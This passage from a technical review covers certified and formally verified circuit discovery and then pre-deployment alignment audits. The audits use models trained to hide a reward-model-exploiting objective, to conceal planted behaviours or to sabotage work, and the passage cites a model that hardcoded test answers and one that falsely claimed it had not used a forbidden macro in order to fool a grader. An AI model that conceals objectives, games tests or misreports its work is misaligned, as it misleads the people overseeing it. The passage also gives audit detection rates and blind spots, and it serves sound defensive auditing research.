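Suppose someone adds, deletes or replaces $r$ examples. A run is unaffected if the random deletion removes all of them, which happens with probability $p^r$. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. A component that starts above $\tau$ keeps its majority if $\tau - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$, and solving for $r$ gives the certified radius:

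$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor.$$

For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues use $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, which gives a radius of one edit in a set of 50 images. For GPT-2 Small, with 100 prompts per task, the radii range from 8 to 59.

The proof doesn't establish that the circuit itself stays the same, although the paper describes the guarantee that way. Suppose a search includes a component unless the subset contains one particular image. If the dataset lacks that image, the component gets 100% of the votes. Adding the image cuts its share to 60%, the proportion of runs that delete the image. That is still a majority but below 95%, so the method abstains and drops the component. One edit has then changed the circuit, even though the certified radius is one. The proof does rule out a component changing from certified in to certified out, or the reverse.

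Another problem with the radii of 42 to 59 is that they use $p = 0.99$, so the average subset contains one prompt and about 37% of subsets contain none. A component therefore can't reach the required 85–95% of the votes unless the search also selects it in runs with no data. If a program redraws the empty subsets, the formula no longer applies, and the same argument gives a radius of 33 instead of 59 for replaced prompts.

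Anani and colleagues also repeated the procedure with 40 seeds for each of 100 ImageNet classes. The mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.973, and it stayed above 0.95 even for the least stable classes. The seeds changed only the random deletions, while the 50 images stayed the same, so this result isn't comparable with the bootstrap average of 0.56 that Méloux and colleagues found for EAP-IG. With 1,000 runs, the vote share of a component near 95% has a standard error of only about 0.7 percentage points, so few components can cross the threshold. The overlap is good evidence that 1,000 runs are enough, but little evidence of what a new set of images would produce.

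Certified circuits are also smaller. On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, they matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 38–75% fewer edges. The accuracy gains on images are harder to interpret because each circuit is scored only on images assigned to its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. On one set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%, so the circuits were clearly not reproducing the network's behaviour. They even scored 98% on images of objects that belong to none of the network's categories.

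The method takes little compute if the search scores each example separately, because a program can store and reuse the scores. On an image classifier, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds this way, compared with one second for a single run. ACDC would have to start again on every subset, because each deletion depends on the earlier ones.

A circuit can be stable and still be wrong. If ACDC always tests the two inputs of an OR gate in the same order, every run drops the same input, and the method certifies the exclusion even though that input can produce the behaviour on its own.

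### Proving agreement over a continuous region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance $\delta$ of the network's for every image that can be made by slightly changing the pixels of three test images of the same class. The largest change allowed to each pixel ranges from 0.001 to 0.015, depending on the dataset. The circuit's output is computed with all other components set to zero.

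To do this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs, then checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than $\delta$. Like the interval method for fixed points, it divides the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. The search goes through the components in turn and removes each one only if the verifier proves that the smaller circuit's output still differs from the network's by at most $\delta$.

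The table compares this with the same search when it tests only the three images. The fifth column gives the share of circuits from the three-image search that stayed within the tolerance over the whole region.

| Network's task | Components | Ordinary circuit size | Proved circuit size | Ordinary circuits that held | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 min |
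| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 min |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 min |

The ordinary search took less than a third of a second. The circuits it found often failed on images almost identical to the ones it had tested, but adding one to three components usually fixed this.

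The guarantee depends heavily on which scores the circuit must match. For the classifiers, Hadad and colleagues compare only the score of the correct class, which for digits may differ by up to 2. Suppose the network gives an image of a 3 a score of 8 for "3" and 5 for "8", while the circuit gives it 7 and 9. The circuit passes but chooses the wrong digit. When they required all ten scores to agree within 4, the average circuit needed 28 of the 34 neurons.

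A second guarantee covers patching, where the circuit runs on a fixed image and the other components take their activations from any image in a small region around it. Proving this guarantee took 3 to 90 minutes per circuit. Circuits found by replacing activations with zeros or averages met the same standard in only 33–63% of cases. These figures exclude checks that timed out, which made up 31% of the checks for CIFAR-10.

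This patching test is weaker than it sounds because its patches come from nearly identical images, rather than from images that don't require the behaviour. A component that is essential for recognizing a digit can still be left out of the circuit, because the patch supplies almost the same value as the original image.

Even a proof that the circuit agrees with the network wouldn't show that the circuit is the network's mechanism. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size from the same search and finds that the more faithful one can perform worse on new prompts. In one group of pairs where this happened, the more faithful circuit did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

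### Four grades of minimality

Proofs that a circuit is minimal also vary in strength. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six components and two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. Component $v_1$ copies $x_2$, while $v_2$ and $v_3$ both copy $x_1$. Components $v_4$ and $v_5$ are both 1 when the inputs differ, and $v_6$ is always 0. The two pairs of duplicates cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$.

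| Grade | Requirement for a working circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | $v_1$ to $v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any combination of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

The locally minimal circuit still contains two unnecessary components, since removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which works alone. The subset-minimal circuit has no unnecessary components, but it is twice the size of the smallest circuit and shares no component with it. Three other pairs are also subset-minimal. Even the smallest circuit may not be unique, as the OR gate shows.

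Stronger forms of minimality take more tests to guarantee. For 72 components, binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in at most seven tests. A single pass through the components takes 72 tests and in general guarantees only that the search passes through a quasi-minimal circuit along the way. Repeating the pass until nothing more can be removed gives a locally minimal circuit in up to 2,628 tests.

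A single pass is guaranteed to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, a property called monotonicity. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller working circuit that lacked some component $c$. When the search tested removing $c$, the remaining circuit still contained the smaller one, so by monotonicity it worked. The search would then have removed $c$, so $c$ couldn't be in the final circuit. The six-component network isn't monotonic, since $v_1$ works alone but fails when $v_2$ is added.

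Hadad and colleagues prove monotonicity for circuits that must satisfy both of their guarantees at once, but only if every mixture of activations from different images in the patching region could also be produced by a single image in that region. In a feedforward network, the first layer determines the second, so this condition fails unless the second layer is constant across the region. When the condition fails, monotonicity may still hold, but their proof doesn't establish it. Timeouts also weaken the minimality guarantee. If the verifier can't decide within its limit of 30 or 45 seconds, the search has to keep a component that may be unnecessary.

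To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, groups of components whose removal breaks the network. If monotonicity holds, every working circuit contains at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest collection of components that meets this condition is a smallest working circuit. They tested only sets of up to three components, so the size of the resulting collection is a lower bound on the circuit's size. If that collection passes the verifier, it is provably as small as possible. On the 34-neuron digit network, this took thousands of verifier calls for each image, spread over 14 parallel workers. Some circuits from the single-pass search matched the lower bound.

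In one case the smallest circuit was empty. Every component was patched, so the "circuit" was the full network running on a nearly identical image, and its output could easily stay within the tolerance. Hadad and colleagues excluded this case, but a circuit with a few components could pass for much the same reason.

### Larger models

Verifiers can't yet produce such proofs for large language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that these methods still work only on small models, and that they certify behaviour without identifying a unique true circuit. Even if a verifier could answer each query about GPT-2 Small in 45 seconds, one pass over the model's edges would take up to 17 days.

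*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers a statistical alternative for researchers who test many candidate circuits and use each result to choose the next test. Its error bounds remain valid no matter when the researcher stops, whereas an ordinary confidence interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance. The bounds make a measured causal effect more trustworthy, but they don't cover every input in a region as a verifier's proof does.

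## What an audit based on these searches can claim

An auditor who examines a language model before its release has to work without a proof for the whole model. Claiming that the model contains a certain structure requires different evidence from claiming that it doesn't, and claiming that a list of its problems is complete requires different evidence again.

One confirmed finding is enough to claim that something is present, even if the search missed much else. The confirmation should come from outside the search. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how a tool that puts activations into words suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Researchers then found training examples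 in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had been left in a foreign language. Those examples are good evidence even if the tool is often wrong.

To claim that something is absent, the auditor needs to know how often the same audit finds it when it is present. Claiming that the audit found every problem is even harder. If an audit has a 90% chance of finding any one problem, and each detection is independent of the others, it finds all of ten problems only 35% of the time.

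Auditing games are the main source of detection rates. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another team tries to find it.

### A model that flatters its grader

The target in Anthropic's 2025 game was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its makers first trained it on invented research about reward models, which are programs that score another model's answers during training. The research described 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the target to act on 47 of these biases and to hide this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective.

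People can't play the same game twice, so Anthropic also built AI agents to play it. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a single agent solved the game in 13% of runs, and that pooling the findings of many parallel agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the invented research and failed with one trained without it. The first SAE may therefore have served mainly as an indirect way to search its training data for incriminating text.

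Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a different agent and an SAE trained only on generic data. The SAE didn't reliably raise the success rate in any setting. It had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model.

Their own tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), did better. One language model describes an activation vector in words, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding. Agents with an NLA could identify the objective even without access to the training data. But the result depended on the layer the NLA was trained on. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network referred to reward models, while those from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through referred only to specific biases. An auditor who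 didn't know the objective would have had no obvious reason to prefer the earlier layer.

### AuditBench

Testing one model can't establish a general detection rate, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

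The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target. The five tools that use activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On targets with the stronger training, these tools lowered the average by about 3.5 points.

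The SAE did help in one case. Some targets were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. In the easiest group of targets, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE, whose AI governance features prompted it to ask about policy. It found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two tools that only vary the prompts.

In another case, the SAE found relevant features but the audit still failed. The target wrote programs that faked success on impossible problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The SAE showed features for the format of programming-contest problems, but the agents then asked generic coding questions. An auditor therefore needs to know the detection rate of the whole audit, including whoever interprets the tool's output.

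AuditBench can't measure a false-alarm rate, because every target has a planted behaviour and a successful run can include nine wrong guesses. A smaller game from January 2026, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), mixed two harmless models with three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide the sabotage. A human auditor read transcripts from an automated testing agent and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured clear evidence in individual ones.

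### Comparisons with simpler methods

An interpretability tool is worth using only if it adds something to methods that take less effort. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools do this, using 720 small models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. The rule used one to four of ten listed attributes. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

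For models that had no training in explaining themselves, the agent was right 75.0% of the time without a tool, 74.9% with SAE features and 73.3% with circuit tracing. The best tool, at 79.7%, was relevance patching, a gradient-based method like the attribution methods used to select circuits. Relevance patching's scores showed which attributes affected the decision, while the SAE's scores separated relevant from irrelevant attributes no better than chance. When the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking them for a reason worked better than any tool, at 81.8%.

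Simple probes are another alternative that takes little compute. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers built on SAE latents with classifiers trained directly on the activations and found no consistent advantage for the SAE, which agrees with the results on *SynthSAEBench*. But a probe needs labelled examples, so an auditor can use one only to look for things they already suspect. The remaining argument for SAEs is that they can reveal things nobody suspected. SAEs have helped only occasionally in the auditing games, which test this ability.

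The auditing games and *Pando* use behaviours that researchers planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead collected odd behaviours that models already had, such as a coding error made because a function's parameter names misled the model. For each behaviour, they edited the prompt, sampled new responses, and measured how the behaviour's frequency changed. Another model then had to predict from the original transcript whether a given edit would change that frequency. Some predictors could also use an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations).

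None of the tools improved on reading the transcript. Their outputs usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never mentioned that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of these behaviours were simple, and that more sophisticated ones may have clearer internal representations.

### What developers do with the tools

Developers publish their test results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on the model's internals that includes large-scale monitoring of activations during training. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that section, the features used there have labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

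NLAs also contributed to that audit. In one training transcript, the model was told not to use macros (a programming shortcut) but used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. Its visible output never mentioned being graded, but the NLA described the line as a trick to mislead a grader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions contain many false claims about the text a model is processing. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved, so, as with SAEs, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct result. The researchers therefore look for general themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at several positions in the text.

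Despite their negative result, Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, still consider the tools used in the company's system cards valuable as evidence about internal states. But they think that causal claims based on tool outputs should count only as suggestive, and that researchers should ideally test them by changing the prompt or the activations. For example, a card that says a model saw its bypass of a permission check as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check without that belief. They add that most case studies in system cards don't show what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone, so it's usually unclear how much the tool added.

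### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. The audit detects 60% of such objectives and raises a false alarm on 10% of harmless models. Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 have a hidden objective and the audit misses 40 of them. It also correctly clears 810 of the 900 harmless ones. The probability that a cleared model has a hidden objective is

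$$\frac{40}{40 + 810} \approx 4.7\%.$$

The clean result has roughly halved the risk. If the detection rate were 22%, the agent's average on AuditBench's hardest group of models, the risk would fall only from 10% to 8.8%. The remaining risk also depends on the starting estimate: with a prior of 50% and the original detection rate, a clean audit would leave a risk of 31%. At a prior of 10%, an alarm raises the risk only to 40%, so the auditor has to follow it up.

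A second clean audit would lower the 4.7% to about 2.1% if its errors were independent of the first audit's, but they may not be. If the audit always finds certain kinds of objective and never finds the others, repeating it gives no further reassurance. In AuditBench, detection rates varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent discovered a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64.

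The detection rate is itself an estimate, often from few cases. Suppose an audit finds the planted behaviour in all 14 of 14 test models. If its true miss rate were $m$, it would do this with probability $(1-m)^{14}$, which is 5% when

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/14} \approx 0.19.$$

At 95% confidence, the true miss rate could therefore still be as high as about 19%. Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 detections in a row. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor caught the three saboteurs and cleared the two harmless models, but these results are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63% and a false-alarm rate of up to 78%.

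These bounds assume that the test models are independent draws from the population the auditor cares about. AuditBench's 56 models consist of four versions for each of 14 planted behaviours. Four models with the same behaviour provide less evidence about which behaviours an audit can find than four models with different behaviours, so for that question the effective sample size is closer to 14 than to 56.

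### Why planted behaviours may be a poor guide

Nobody knows whether hidden objectives that arise by accident in training resemble the planted ones. Brief training on a narrow topic can leave obvious traces in a model's activations, which would make a planted behaviour unrealistically easy to find.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of planting a quirk affects whether it is detected. They used one of seven training methods to give each small model one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the researchers had worked it into the model's original preference training, which is closer to how an accidental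 behaviour might arise. The rate was 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's outputs. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

The best results also generally came from comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk. Many real models have no such version, because nobody knows when in training a problem arose.

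These models have only about a billion parameters and their quirks are trivial, so the percentages won't carry over to a large model with a dangerous objective. The spread between training methods is more useful. Detection rates could be several times higher with one training method than with another, even for the same behaviour at the same strength.

Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find, by damaging the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* with a gentler method and compared them with the originals, which had lost some of their general abilities. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they favour, improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. *Pando* may therefore understate how well the logit lens works, though this doesn't show that SAEs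 would have done better on less damaged models.

An auditor can't correct for these effects with a fixed adjustment, because they work in opposite directions. The auditor could plant behaviours by several methods and report the detection rate for each, which would at least show how much the rate depends on the planting method.

### From a circuit to a regulatory filing

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that includes "the general logic of the AI system". A provider could try to meet this requirement with a circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity*, dated August 2026, asks whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same software would file the same statement.

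The study reran circuit searches for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 Small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. The settings covered the scoring method, the replacement activations, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompts and the random sample. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour arises and how many components it involves. Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit that passed the size rule.

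Two of these combinations, picked at random, gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) attributed it to a few components in late layers. When every analyst had to use the same evaluation metric, 59.4% of pairs still disagreed.

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. Among pairs of equal-sized circuits, 27.1% disagreed when the statement named only the layers. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the searches found some real structure.

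A careful analyst would also have rejected some of these circuits, because a third of them had only 10 edges and accuracy was as low as 51% at some sizes. But among the larger circuits, with 100 to 2,000 edges, 43–58% of equal-sized pairs still led to different statements.

The study covers one small model and one task, and all its searches score edges by their gradients. A planned replication on Pythia-160M had not yet been run. The percentages therefore can't be applied to a modern high-risk system, but a provider could use the same procedure to test its own filing. The proposed rule is to list the defensible settings in advance and accept a statement only if a large enough share of them, such as 80%, lead to it.

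### What an audit report should state

A reader can judge a finding or a clean result only if the report includes the following:

- The search budget, meaning the layers, prompts, starting points and dictionary sizes that the auditor tried, and the number of hours or agent runs spent on interpreting the output. Unsuccessful searches belong in the total.
- The number of repeats with new seeds and new samples of data, and how much the results varied. If the conclusion depends on a circuit, the report should also give the share of defensible settings that lead to the same conclusion.
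- The score of the same analysis on a null baseline, such as a randomized network, along with what an auditor could conclude from the transcripts alone.
- The detection rate on planted cases, with the number of cases, a confidence limit and the methods used to plant them. The report should give the false-alarm rate on harmless models in the same way.
- The scope of the claim. Treutlein and colleagues, for example, tested models that made no attempt to hide their sabotage, so their result supports a claim about overt saboteurs but not about a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test.
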